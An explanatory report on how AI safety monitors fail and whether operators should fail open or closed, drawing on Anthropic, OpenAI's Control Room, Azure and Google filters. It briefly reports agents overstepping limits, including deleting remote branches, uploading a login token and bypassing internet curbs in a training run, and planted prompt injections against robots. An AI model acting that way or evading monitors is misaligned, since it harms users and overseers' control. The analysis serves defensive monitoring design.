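# When a Failed Safety Monitor in a Deployed AI System May Be Bypassed, and What Must Be Logged

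## How safety monitors fail and what an operator can do next

A safety monitor is an automated component that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions for harm. Some monitors are small classifiers that cover one subject, such as biological weapons. Others are keyword filters, probes that read a model's internal activity, or a second language model instructed to review the first one's output. Monitors are one kind of safeguard, a term for anything that prevents, detects or limits harm, including access limits, the model's own refusals and human review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes defences that combine model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment), blocking safeguards, monitoring and incident response.

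Monitors are software, and they break. When one does, the operator, meaning the organisation that runs the AI system, has to stop the service, run it without the check, or substitute another check until engineers have repaired the monitor. An operator that keeps the system running while knowing that a monitor is off, skipped or faulty has decided on a bypass. How defensible that decision is depends a good deal on how the monitor failed. If a filter crashed a minute ago, the operator has to consider the next hour of traffic, but if it has been approving everything for a month, the operator also has to consider the month of traffic that went unexamined.

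### Where a check can fail

A customer might ask an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, to tidy up a company's sales records. In a fully equipped service, an input filter checks the request before the model works on it, an output filter checks the answer, and another monitor reviews the agent's actions. If any of these checks finds a problem, the service should block the request or raise an alert, and a stop mechanism should be able to halt the work.

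A crash is the input filter's most obvious failure because it produces errors that alert staff. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, a study of AI failures that no measurement reveals, put the median time to detect infrastructure faults at two hours. A timeout is harder to deal with because the filter still runs but answers too late, perhaps because traffic has doubled, leaving the service with a waiting user and no verdict. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, lists the fact that systems time out instead of crashing among the reasons faults in language-model applications escape detection.

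A working filter can also fail to block a request because it never runs on it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, from May 2025 to April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so traffic that should have drawn attention left no log entries to review.

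The model itself can also change. Its trained refusals are a safeguard, though not a monitor, and a new version may refuse less or phrase things in ways that the output filter handles badly. Monitors that are language models are vulnerable to version changes too. Vinay cites evidence that changing a model's version or settings can disrupt previously stable behaviour. Bajaj gives an example from March 2023, when developers using OpenAI's GPT-4 reported changed behaviour although no update had been announced. The change came to light on a developer forum about a week after it began, and no production alert fired. A monitor rented from an outside provider could lose accuracy in the same way while still returning a prompt, well-formed verdict on every request.

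At the output filter, the verdict may also arrive in a form that the surrounding code cannot use. This happens mostly when the monitor is a language model, because it answers in text. In *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of systems that supervise language models, only six of 19 systems classified every one of 21,277 prompts from collections on jailbreaks and prompt injection (attempts to get a model to break its rules or follow hidden instructions). In the benchmark's separate content-moderation tests, the unusable replies included refusals, truncated text and text that the software could not parse. The material that a monitor is supposed to judge can itself trigger a refusal. The benchmark leaves replies without a verdict out of the scoring, but a live service still has to handle the request.

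Sometimes a monitor's verdict is fine but the software reads it in the wrong place. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes a guard model that emits two line breaks before its answer. The researchers' software at first looked for the "safe" or "unsafe" label at the very start, where neither label had any real probability, so it reported a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything. The error occurred in a research measurement that no users depended on. As a simple fix, the researchers now check the two labels' combined probability at the position the software reads, and treat anything well short of 100% as a format fault.

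The agent's actions need a different sort of review, because a step that looks harmless on its own can be part of a harmful sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor the company built for a long-task model it tried out internally. The monitor follows the agent's whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. False alarms are also a failure, because a monitor that stops too much legitimate work gives the people who deal with it a reason to want it removed. In the *BELLS-O* jailbreak and injection tests, several hundred of about 9,000 blocks by model providers' own guardrails were of benign prompts.

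A correct alert may not lead to any action. Bajaj has a category for alerts that reach the wrong team or no team, and Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found faults in how its process interpreted some alerts. An alert also needs a mechanism that stops the work. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes one for the company's research systems. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job receives an ID, and whenever the job needs output from a model, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks with Control Room whether that ID still has permission. A monitor that detects trouble sends a termination request, Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engine stops giving it output. This takes up to 35 seconds because the system caches permissions to handle the volume of requests.

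Those 35 seconds start at the decision to intervene, so they exclude the time a monitor takes to notice a problem and the time a person takes to decide. In September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, staff stopped a training run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Control Room also covers only research workloads. OpenAI has separate ways to take down the models it serves to the public.

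### Silent failure

Unlike a crash, a silent failure raises no error when the monitor stops working properly. The Anthropic flag, the misread label and the unannounced update are all silent failures.

Bajaj defines the condition formally. Let M be the set of measurements an operator has in place and s the state of the system. The function δ(s, M) equals 1 if at least one measurement reads outside its normal range, and 0 otherwise. A system that is failing while δ = 0 can keep failing indefinitely. The failure is discovered only when someone adds a measurement or audits the outputs, or when harm becomes visible elsewhere.

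In Bajaj's worked example, a team takes three weeks to notice a problem that no alert covers. The service's responses start to get longer, which uses up storage and slows everything down, and the team discovers this while going through a backlog of support tickets. The example is a composite of patterns from several enterprise deployments and concerns response length, not safety, so the three-week figure is only illustrative.

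Better evidence comes from 36 real incidents that Bajaj collected from court documents, regulatory filings, company postmortems and similar sources. In 19 of them no alert fired. The median time to detection was 72 hours overall, but 720 hours (30 days) for the five incidents in which the evaluation machinery itself was faulty. Anthropic's eleven months was more than ten times that 30-day median. Bajaj's figures deserve some caution. Bajaj, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, labelled the incidents. An outside engineer separately classified 20 of them and agreed on every one, but this supports the categories more than the detection times. Public records also overrepresent severe cases, and the collection covers AI failures in general, including invented legal citations. Still, faulty evaluation machinery plausibly takes longer to detect, because it is the usual means of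 noticing a problem.

Bajaj also separates failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a known but missing check would have caught. Most silent failures of safety monitors probably belong to the second group. An operator can send a small, steady stream of test requests that the filter must block, and will then learn within minutes if the filter has begun to approve everything. However, the tests have to take the same route as the traffic. A test request on Anthropic's ordinary route would presumably have shown the classifiers working while the contractor platforms ran without them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a record of eight weeks of failures in a live agent system, likewise found the longest-lasting faults at the connections between simple parts that each worked correctly. Thousands of tests and hundreds of automated checks prevented none of the new failures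 there, although they kept 87% from recurring, and the best detector was a person reading the system's output.

A silent failure lengthens the operator's exposure time, which starts when the monitor fails, even if nobody notices, and ends when someone restores the monitor or stops the service. The failure becomes a bypass only when the operator learns of it and leaves the system running, because a bypass requires a decision.

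### What the word "bypass" covers

An operator can switch a monitor off or route traffic around it. That traffic then gets no verdicts, and unless the operator stores it separately, nobody can reconstruct what the monitor would have caught. The one advantage is that everyone who knows about the decision also knows that the check is missing.

Leaving a faulty monitor in line is harder to evaluate. It may still catch some problems, but it also keeps producing verdicts that people and downstream software will trust unless someone flags the fault. Its approvals also accumulate in the logs, where they are weak evidence of safety. An operator who chooses this course needs to know roughly what the monitor still detects, and the fault often makes that uncertain.

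Overriding a monitor that works but blocks too much is usually narrower than bypassing one that has failed. The monitor still produces a verdict, someone sets it aside for a particular request or category, and the log can show both the verdict and the override. OpenAI's trajectory monitor lets users do this for a single session. The weakness is that the user who judges whether the alarm was false also wants the task finished. An override that covers a whole category of requests for a month differs little from switching the monitor off for that category.

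Security engineers also use "bypass" to describe a user, or the model itself, getting past a safeguard. This is an attack or a malfunction that the operator has not chosen and usually wants to end, and the remedy is a better safeguard. When the operator chooses the bypass, the questions are who approved it, for how long and on what evidence. An operator's bypass can also lead to an attack if outsiders learn about it.

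### The five responses

Once a monitor has failed, the operator has five courses open, alone or in combination:

1. Stop the service, or the part of it that depends on the monitor.
2. Serve requests unscreened.
3. Switch to a substitute monitor, such as an older version or a simpler filter.
4. Restrict the service to certain users or functions.
5. Serve now and screen later.

A substitute monitor is a compensating safeguard, a measure that does some or all of the failed monitor's job until the repair. It helps only if the original fault has not disabled it too and people know it is in use. Vinay describes systems that fall back to weaker models to save money and lose accuracy without triggering any alert. A monitor that falls back in this way hides a fault that operators would otherwise have seen.

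After stopping a system, operators often restore it with restrictions. When OpenAI's long-running model showed failures that earlier tests had missed, the company paused internal access, added the trajectory monitor and other measures, and then restored limited access. In that case the existing evaluations had been too narrow and no monitor had failed, but the same sequence applies directly when a monitor does fail.

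With delayed screening, the operator keeps serving users while the monitor is down, stores the unscreened traffic, and checks it once the monitor is back. Anthropic did this retrospectively, running a model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every human turn from the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, reviewers read those 62 by hand, along with a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse beyond a handful of conversations with possible dual uses. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that similar undiscovered gaps had become more likely. The search was possible only because the raw transcripts had survived. Delayed screening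 also cannot take back an answer that someone has already read, so Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which checks afterwards, from blocking interventions.

### A choice already in the code

A request needs an answer within seconds, so the first response to a monitor failure comes from error-handling code that an engineer wrote months earlier. A service that fails closed then refuses requests, while one that fails open lets them through unchecked, as happens by default with Microsoft's hosted content filter.

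*PolicyGuard* (2026), which presents a filter against leaks of sensitive data through AI coding agents, states the rule in detail. The filter blocks the prompt if the classifier takes longer than ten seconds, its reply is not valid JSON (a standard data format), the network or login fails, or the verdict is a word that the code does not recognise. The paper justifies this on the grounds that a missed leak is irreversible, while a false alarm merely inconveniences a developer. That ranking of harms seems right for a coding tool but may be wrong for a service that people urgently need. OpenAI made the same choice for Control Room, so the inference engine denies every request if Control Room goes down.

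Error-handling code can also make up a verdict, which is worse than either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a case from the development of an AI judge, a model that scores other models' work. An automated edit replaced the judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder, so its replies no longer had the expected format. The parser handled the errors by entering a score of 3 for every dimension. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human scores than the original judge's 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the selection software promoted the broken version. Only a human audit caught the problem. The judge wasn't handling live traffic, but a deployed monitor would fail in the same way if its parser entered "safe" for replies it couldn't read, and its statistics might even improve.

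Code that lets a request through when the safety monitor times out handles each request separately. This may be a reasonable way to absorb a brief failure, but during a six-hour outage it means serving the public without screening. Unless something counts the failures and alerts a person once they pass a limit, the operator can go from the first situation to the second without making a decision. By the time anyone meets to discuss a bypass, the service may have been running on one for hours, and they are deciding whether to leave the default in place.

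## The case for stopping the service

The idea that a system should refuse when its check is missing long predates AI services. In 1975, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting information in computers. One of these, fail-safe defaults, is that users have no access unless there is a reason to grant it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Friday Star Wars* quotes their view that the reverse, allowing access unless there is a reason to refuse it, "presents the wrong psychological base for secure system design".

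By that standard, most safety monitors are designed backwards. A biological weapons classifier checks each request for grounds to refuse it and allows the request if it finds none. Failing closed partly corrects this by requiring a "safe" verdict, so a late, missing or unreadable verdict blocks the request. But a broken classifier that returns "safe" for everything still lets every request through. The operator has to discover that silent failure some other way and then decide to stop the service.

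Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that errors that allow improper access go unnoticed in normal use, because ordinary users don't attempt it. An error that locks people out soon brings complaints. If Anthropic's servers had withheld every answer until a classifier had checked it, the flag that switched off the classifiers for its contractors would probably have halted those platforms on the first day. Somebody would then have fixed it in May 2025, eleven months earlier than it was fixed.

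### What can happen while the check is off

Operators judge a service safe with its monitors running. OpenAI, for example, evaluates whether its combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. If one of those protections fails, that judgement no longer applies to the system in use. OpenAI designs its protections so that others help if one fails, and the remaining layers may be enough. But someone has to establish that they are enough without the failed monitor, and probably nobody has done so in the first hour of an outage.

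For accidents, an operator that knows how often its monitor blocks something can roughly estimate what gets through while the monitor is down. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from Anthropic's log of harm that its coding agents caused or attempted by taking too much initiative. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic's classifier for such actions missed 17% of 52 real cases. That is a high miss rate, but all 52 would have run if the classifier had been down and actions had been allowed through. Delayed screening would have found the uploaded token only after others had had the chance to read it.

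Past block rates are a less reliable guide to deliberate misuse, because they were recorded when people expected the monitor to work. If people learn that it is down, those it blocked before can try again. Failing open also gives them a reason to cause an outage, because overloading or interrupting the monitor would let their requests through unchecked, whereas a service that fails closed would return only an error message.

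This argument rests on incentives more than on documented cases. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, describes an attacker who keeps a robot stopped by feeding it false warnings. Failing closed, or stopping the service when the monitor fails, likewise lets an attacker cause an outage by attacking the safety system. For most services an outage is still better than a leak, because operators notice an outage quickly and may never notice a leak, but failing closed is a poor choice when the attacker's goal is the outage itself.

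### A rule made before the outage

Once a service is down, customers complain and revenue falls before there is any evidence about the harm avoided. The case for keeping it down rests on harm that has not happened, so the people deciding have a strong incentive to conclude that the risk is acceptable.

A rule adopted beforehand shifts the burden of proof to those who want to continue. Under OpenAI's rule for flags from the monitors on its training runs and evaluations, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

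The training run that OpenAI staff stopped by hand in September 2026 illustrates the value of such a limit. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically. NDTV reports that when it didn't, staff were confused about whether it was supposed to stop, and two and a half hours passed. A pause after 30 minutes of doubt would have ended the run about two hours sooner.

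The phrase "expected to pause" leaves the decision to people, and a company can suspend its own rule when a launch is at stake. There is also everyday pressure to run without monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. Enforcing the pause in software would strengthen the commitment because individual teams could not argue their way out of it.

### Control Room

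OpenAI's Control Room, announced on 9 November 2026, is such a system. The inference engine checks a job identifier at each request. OpenAI also requires every research job that involves agents to have an approved safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

In a reinforcement-learning run, where a model learns by trial and reward, another model reviews everything the model in training does. If the reviewing model finds a serious enough problem, it can send the stop order itself, and every engine then rejects that job, whichever model the job would use.

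The engines also reject every request while Control Room is down, whether because of a bug or because someone disabled it on purpose. According to Diario TI, this safeguard already covered all research jobs with frontier models at the time of the announcement, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the remaining research jobs within days.

If the system caches a job's permission just before the stop order, the job can keep receiving output for up to 35 seconds, until the cached copy expires. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

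OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers write their own job code and change it often, so a stop that relied on that code might fail when the code does. All research inference passes through a few uniform code paths, and continuous sweeps look for engines started without Control Room. As CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, a stopped job's process may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model.

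Control Room covers only research, so it does not show that OpenAI would turn away paying customers when a check fails. OpenAI has not stated how quickly it can take down a public model. Every performance figure comes from OpenAI, and CIOL reports that the company has not disclosed how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

Engines refuse a job when Control Room is down or when a stop order has arrived. But if the reviewing model crashes, no stop order arrives, and going by the published description, the job would keep its permission. OpenAI may handle this case elsewhere. One fix would be to let permission expire unless the monitor keeps renewing it, so that the job stops if the monitor fails, even if nobody notices the failure.

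### Refusing only what needs a verdict

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies a narrower version of the rule to paying users. In its auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced this default for most subscription plans, so a classifier outage now affects many people.

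Anthropic handles two faults differently. If its server does not review a session, for instance because a company's own gateway drops the request for review, Claude Code sends its own requests to a classifier, which amounts to a substitute monitor. Claude Code denies an action if the server is reviewing the session but returns no verdict on that action, because the check timed out, the response broke off early or the result was unreadable.

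Much of the agent's work needs no verdict from the monitor. This includes reading and searching files, and making edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse through version control. Most shell commands and web requests do need a verdict. During a monitor outage, the agent can therefore still read and edit code but can't deploy it. This is much better for a developer than losing the whole service. The actions that need a verdict are roughly those where mistakes are hard to undo.

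The weakness of stopping the service is that users may respond by turning off the checks. Claude Code has a setting that skips permission checks, and someone whose agent has just failed on its fifth command has an obvious reason to choose it. Anthropic designed auto mode to replace that setting for people who were tired of approving prompts, but a fail-closed rule that triggers too often may push them back to it, leaving them with less screening than a more tolerant rule would. If auto mode is unavailable when a session starts, Claude Code returns to asking the user. This is safer than skipping the checks, but Anthropic found that users accept 93% of such prompts.

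Robots need a different rule, because refusing every action can be dangerous, for example when a robot is blocking a hospital corridor. In AuthGuard-R, an ordinary action goes ahead only if two independent gates accept it. One compares the action with a mission that the operator has cryptographically signed, and the other checks physical safety. If a required detail is missing or ambiguous, the robot rejects the action or asks for clarification. An emergency controller sits with the gates in the trusted part of the system, outside the language model's control, so a few protective actions can stay available while the robot refuses everything else.

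Attackers can also exploit an emergency exception. One attack type that Chepuri and Srivastava define, the false emergency, instructs the robot to stop, wait or return to base. The list of emergency actions therefore has to be short and fixed in advance, and text that the model reads should not be able to trigger them. In 240 attack trials with two language models, the models followed a planted instruction 109 times, and the mission gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. This preliminary result is encouraging for a working gate, but the trials tested hostile instructions, so they don't show how a robot would behave when the gate is not working.

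### When the check takes the service down

A service that fails closed cannot be more available than its monitor. Shared control systems have already caused outages of this kind. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) traces one to a faulty code change on a cluster that mainly managed low-priority work but also some public traffic. One model's service was degraded for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT search had high error rates for about 35.

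A monitor can also cut off a healthy service. InfoQ's *High Availability Is Not Resilience* describes a routine encryption upgrade that silently broke the health checks on a cloud system. The network that distributed users' traffic stopped sending it to an entire region, although the region was working and internal dashboards showed nothing wrong. These health checks were not safety monitors, but the service depended on them in the same way.

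The usual answer is redundancy. A monitor that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If two such monitors could each do the job alone and failed independently, both would be down at once for about 32 seconds a year. Their failures are seldom independent, since a bad update or an overloaded network can take out both, so the real figure will be somewhere between 32 seconds and nine hours.

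A monitor with several stages can also become stricter when one of them fails. As Anthropic first described it, Claude Code's classifier runs a fast filter and sends only the actions it flags to a slower review. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the two stages together, but it missed 6.6% of dangerous actions, compared with 17%. If the slower review failed, an operator could treat every flag from the fast filter as final, though Anthropic does not describe using the classifier this way. The service would stay up with no loss of protection against the actions tested. Users would see about twenty times as many false blocks, which is annoying but tolerable for an hour.

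Short-lived cached permissions help with very brief outages. Suppose each permission lasts 35 seconds, jobs renew theirs at random moments, and the engines accept stored copies while the permission service is down. A ten-second outage would then interrupt about 29% of jobs, and one of 35 seconds or more would interrupt them all. A longer cache would cover longer outages, but it would also delay every stop order, which conflicts with OpenAI's aim of an instant stop. Caching also suits some checks better than others. A permission to run a job can remain valid for half a minute, but a content filter's approval of one message is no evidence about the next.

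### Stopping partway

Stopping can also do damage when an agent is partway through a task. The agent may have moved half of a company's customer records to a new system, or taken a website offline for maintenance and not yet brought it back online. Refusing further model output prevents new mistakes but leaves the work half-finished.

Some tools let an operator stop work without cancelling it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Control Channel* documents the commands for running evaluations in its testing software, Inspect. An operator can drain a task, so that no new samples start and those in progress finish normally. Pausing a task also prevents new work from starting, with an option to hold the samples in progress, and the operator can resume the task later. The operator can also end the task by cancelling it.

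Draining a service after its monitor fails lets the work in progress finish unscreened. This may take only seconds for a chatbot's answer, but for an agent with six hours of work left, it would amount to bypassing the monitor. Pausing the agent is better because it can resume where it left off once the monitor is repaired. If a task can't safely be left half done, the operator can approve a few closing steps in advance, such as undoing an incomplete database change, and set a time limit on them. This applies the robot's emergency exception to software, and the steps are safest when ordinary code carries them out without calling the model.

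Stopping the service also harms people who need it, and nearly everyone it cuts off was doing nothing dangerous. How much it harms them depends heavily on what they were using the service for. A student who can't get help with an essay can wait or use another tool, but someone who relies on the service to communicate, or to understand a doctor's instructions, may have no alternative at that moment. An operator can limit the harm by stopping only the functions that relied on the failed monitor. It can also leave up a fixed page of emergency numbers, which needs no monitor because it doesn't use a model, though the page is a poor replacement for people who have no alternative.

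## The case for keeping the service running

Most requests to an AI service are harmless. Suppose a filter rightly blocks one request in a thousand. If the service shuts down whenever the filter fails, the operator turns away 999 ordinary requests for each harmful one it stops, and some of the people who sent those requests depend on the answers. If the service keeps running, the harmful request still has to get past the model's own refusals, and the operator may later notice the account that sent it. With these other safeguards in place, a short gap in the filter adds only a little risk.

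Failing closed interrupts agents more often, because a long task needs many checks. An agent that calls its model 50 times, with a check on each prompt and each answer, needs 100 verdicts. If one check in a thousand fails at random, a service that ends a task at the first missing verdict would lose about 9.5% of such tasks.

Developers frustrated by outages can remove an optional filter, much as some Claude Code users skip its permission checks, or move to a provider with a looser one. A filter that fails open once in a thousand requests still checks the other 999, while a removed filter checks none. This is the strongest argument for keeping the service running, because it should persuade even an operator who cares only about safety. But the evidence for it is thin, since developers who threaten to leave mostly complain about filters that block the wrong content, not about outages.

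Retries also weaken the case for failing open. If failures are brief and independent, retrying each failed check once cuts the failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million, and the share of interrupted tasks to about 0.01%. The operator can therefore usually handle a brief fault by retrying, and only has to consider failing open when the outage lasts longer than a user will wait.

### What Azure does when its filter is down

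Azure OpenAI lets businesses use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Its filter uses classifiers to check prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The customer's program receives the answer with HTTP status 200, the standard success code, just as it would after a clean check. An error object in the `content_filter_results` field indicates the failure, with the code `content_filter_error` and the message "The contents are not filtered".

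A blocked prompt, by contrast, returns HTTP status 400, an error that most software detects without special code. Developers therefore learn early how their product handles a blocked prompt, but they could run it for years without learning what happens when the filter fails.

Microsoft advises customers to check that the error object is absent. The customer has to write the code that checks every answer for it, and decide whether to discard an unfiltered answer, try again, run another check or show it anyway. If the answer streams in segments, the user may have read some of it before the code finds the error. A customer who wants to screen traffic later should also keep copies of it, because Microsoft doesn't store prompts or answers for filtering.

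There is a reasonable argument for leaving this decision to the customer. Microsoft can tell that its filter is down, but only the customer knows whether a given answer is going to a bank's programmers or to a 14-year-old. However, the customer has to read the field to learn about the outage, and the service also fails open for every customer who never read that part of the documentation.

The filter's result field can be hard to interpret. *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error* (henry_coding101, 2025) describes a blocklist, a list of forbidden terms, that the developer had written to catch a Cantonese expression for wrist-cutting that the standard filter didn't recognise. The blocklist worked on prompts, but the check on answers returned the error every time. The answer printed in the post contains the forbidden expression but happened to be harmless, because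 the model had misinterpreted the expression as clapping and wrote about applause. Other users suggested checking the rule, the region and the usage limits, but none of them found the cause.

In that response, the error was in the field `content_filter_result`, while the plural `content_filter_results` was present but empty. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* told customers to check the singular field, but the current documentation names the plural one, so code that follows it would have missed the error. A cautious customer would check both fields. Treating an empty field as a failure would be stricter still, but Microsoft also describes successful calls whose responses contain no filtering details, so an empty field can be ambiguous.

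The argument for failing open depends on the gap lasting only minutes, but one user's report shows that the error can persist. A single report doesn't establish how often this happens.

### Other companies' defaults

Google's Model Armor filter has opposite defaults in two products. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that the developer platform skips the filter and continues if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. Google warns that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses. In blocking mode, the platform still reports configuration errors, such as a missing permission or an exhausted quota. This distinction makes sense because a lost connection usually comes back by itself, while someone has to fix a missing permission. It works less well for a region without Model Armor, where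 requests will go unscreened until Google extends the service.

Customers also have to turn on Google's logging to see the filter's results. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, part of the documentation for the testing tool Promptfoo, points out that a normal answer with no block signal doesn't prove the filter ran, and recommends counting skipped checks separately from clean ones.

Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise* states that Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for company staff, blocks every interaction by default when Model Armor fails. The customer can choose to fail open instead. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise* states that blocked queries don't count as breaches of Google's service guarantee in either mode, so the customer bears any disruption from the stricter default. The products may differ because an outage on the developer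 platform would take down other companies' products, while an office assistant's users can usually wait.

OpenAI's Guardrails library lets developers add checks to their own programs. If a check fails to run, the library by default continues and reports that the check was not triggered, as it would for a clean request. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", which is nearly the reverse of what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by fail-safe defaults. Developers have to switch on the stricter "Fail-Secure Mode", which raises an error. OpenAI's example is a check that fails because of an invalid model name. A typing mistake like that would persist, so requests would keep passing until somebody noticed. In the library's TypeScript version, a separate field, `executionFailed`, distinguishes a check that didn't run from one that found nothing.

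Cloudflare's gateway (software that passes requests between applications and model providers) handles a failed check according to what the check was for. Customers set each category of harm to either block or flag. If the checking model doesn't answer and at least one category is set to block, the gateway blocks the request, according to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*. If the customer only wanted content flagged, the gateway lets the request through unchecked, which Cloudflare explains as putting availability first. This seems the most defensible of these defaults, because a flag would never have stopped the request and the customer loses only a warning.

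Another gateway, AISIX, used to let requests through by default when a filter's checking service was unreachable. Since version 0.11.0, it has blocked them by default, according to *Guardrail Behavior*, a page of its documentation. Operators can still choose to fail open, and the gateway then writes the reason, such as a timeout, into the record of that request so that they can set an alert on it.

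That record has gaps, however. AISIX never screens its file routes, through which users upload and download documents, whatever filters the operator has attached, so it makes no difference there whether a filter fails open or closed. The usage record for a file leaves the filter fields empty and doesn't mark the missing check. An operator who attached a fail-closed filter to the whole system could believe that it covered uploads, much as Anthropic's classifiers appeared to be running while contractor traffic went around them.

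Upgrades can also change what a setting does. The fail-open setting on AISIX's built-in keyword and personal-data filters used to have no effect. An upgrade makes it take effect, so a filter that was set to "true" years ago and forgotten will start letting through content that the gateway can't read. *Guardrail Behavior* tells operators to review those settings before they upgrade.

### When the filter blocks the wrong things

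A filter that is running can still deny people the service. In *Azure OpenAI* (November 2025), Müller described a company that was extending its documentation tool for doctors to psychologists and psychiatrists. Azure's self-harm filter blocked notes that clinicians have to record, such as "suicidal thoughts considered / denied" and "no self-injury intentions". The company had loosened its filter settings as far as it could and had asked for an exception, without any visible result. Müller wrote that the company would have to switch providers if the blocking continued.

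These notes should have passed under Microsoft's definitions. Microsoft classes self-harm terms in a medical context as "safe", and personal accounts of self-harm, including seeking professional help, as "low". The default setting blocks only "medium" and "high". So the filter was malfunctioning for these users, but unlike a crash, this failure would not have triggered an outage alert.

Over-blocking can disable another safeguard. Elhanafy (2025) was building an agent meant to call a tool when it recognised signs of self-harm. Even with the self-harm filter at its lowest level of blocking, the agent sometimes failed to call the tool as instructed, or its run stopped before completion. A person in distress might then get neither the model's help nor the response the developer had planned.

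Cases like these are a good reason to override a filter. The operator knows which content the filter gets wrong and can change the rule for that content and those users, leaving the rest of the filter in place.

According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, every Azure customer can choose whether the filter blocks content from low, medium or high severity upwards. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a harm category off or set it to "annotate only", which means the classifier labels content without blocking it. For a psychiatric service, "annotate only" looks better than turning the category off, because reviewers could still see what the filter would have blocked.

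A Microsoft moderator who answered Müller listed what the company generally expects before it grants a medical exception:

- a signed agreement on handling health data
- verified identities for the clinicians
- full audit logs
- documented patient consent
- secure storage and retention rules
- limits on who can see unfiltered text

The moderator suggested that, in the meantime, a speech service could transcribe the session and a clinician could review the text before any of it went to the language model. This is a compensating safeguard, but it takes up some of the time the product was meant to save.

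These conditions are sensible, but many customers never get the chance to meet them. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme, and *Configure content filters* adds that customers cannot currently become managed. In *Azure OpenAI API*, Bell (2026) wrote on behalf of a startup that handles sensitive material. The startup had already set the filter to block only high-severity content, but one prompt stayed blocked even after staff removed everything that could be misread. Microsoft rejected the startup's application, giving the reason as "Unmanaged".

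Microsoft may have good reason for this, since it can more easily hold a customer to its promises if it knows that customer well. But a startup with every safeguard on the list would get the same refusal as one with none. It would then have to put up with the blocks, find a workaround or move to a provider that may screen less. Supporters of failing open argue that outages create pressure to remove the filter, and over-blocking creates the same pressure when customers have no usable way to get an exception.

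### Where the argument is weak

Failing open is easiest to defend for a filter that catches only minor harms, such as swearing in an office assistant. Commercial filters are rarely that narrow. Microsoft's definitions for Azure's classifiers cover everything from "You are so stupid" to child sexual abuse material and instructions for suicide. Most of what a filter catches may be mild, but when the whole filter fails, severe content also goes unchecked. An operator that wants to fail open for insults needs a separate monitor that fails closed for the severe categories.

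The case is much weaker when the filter is the main barrier to severe harm, as a biological weapons classifier may be. One harmful answer could then outweigh the benefit of answering the 999 harmless requests. The claim that other safeguards remain also needs checking. Azure has separate abuse monitoring that looks for suspicious patterns in a customer's use, but Microsoft lists the frequency and severity of detected harmful content as one of its signals. If a shared classifier is down, the monitoring may have less information to work with. Some customers also have approval to modify the abuse monitoring, so they may have even less protection.

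Services for children are another exception. Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* describes a school chatbot, EdChat, that nearly 1,500 students tested in eight secondary schools. An official at the education department behind it complained that public chatbots had no guardrails on how students might use them. EdChat was suitable for schools largely because of its filter, so running it unfiltered would remove much of the reason for offering it. Closing it for an hour would do little harm by comparison, because students can ask a teacher.

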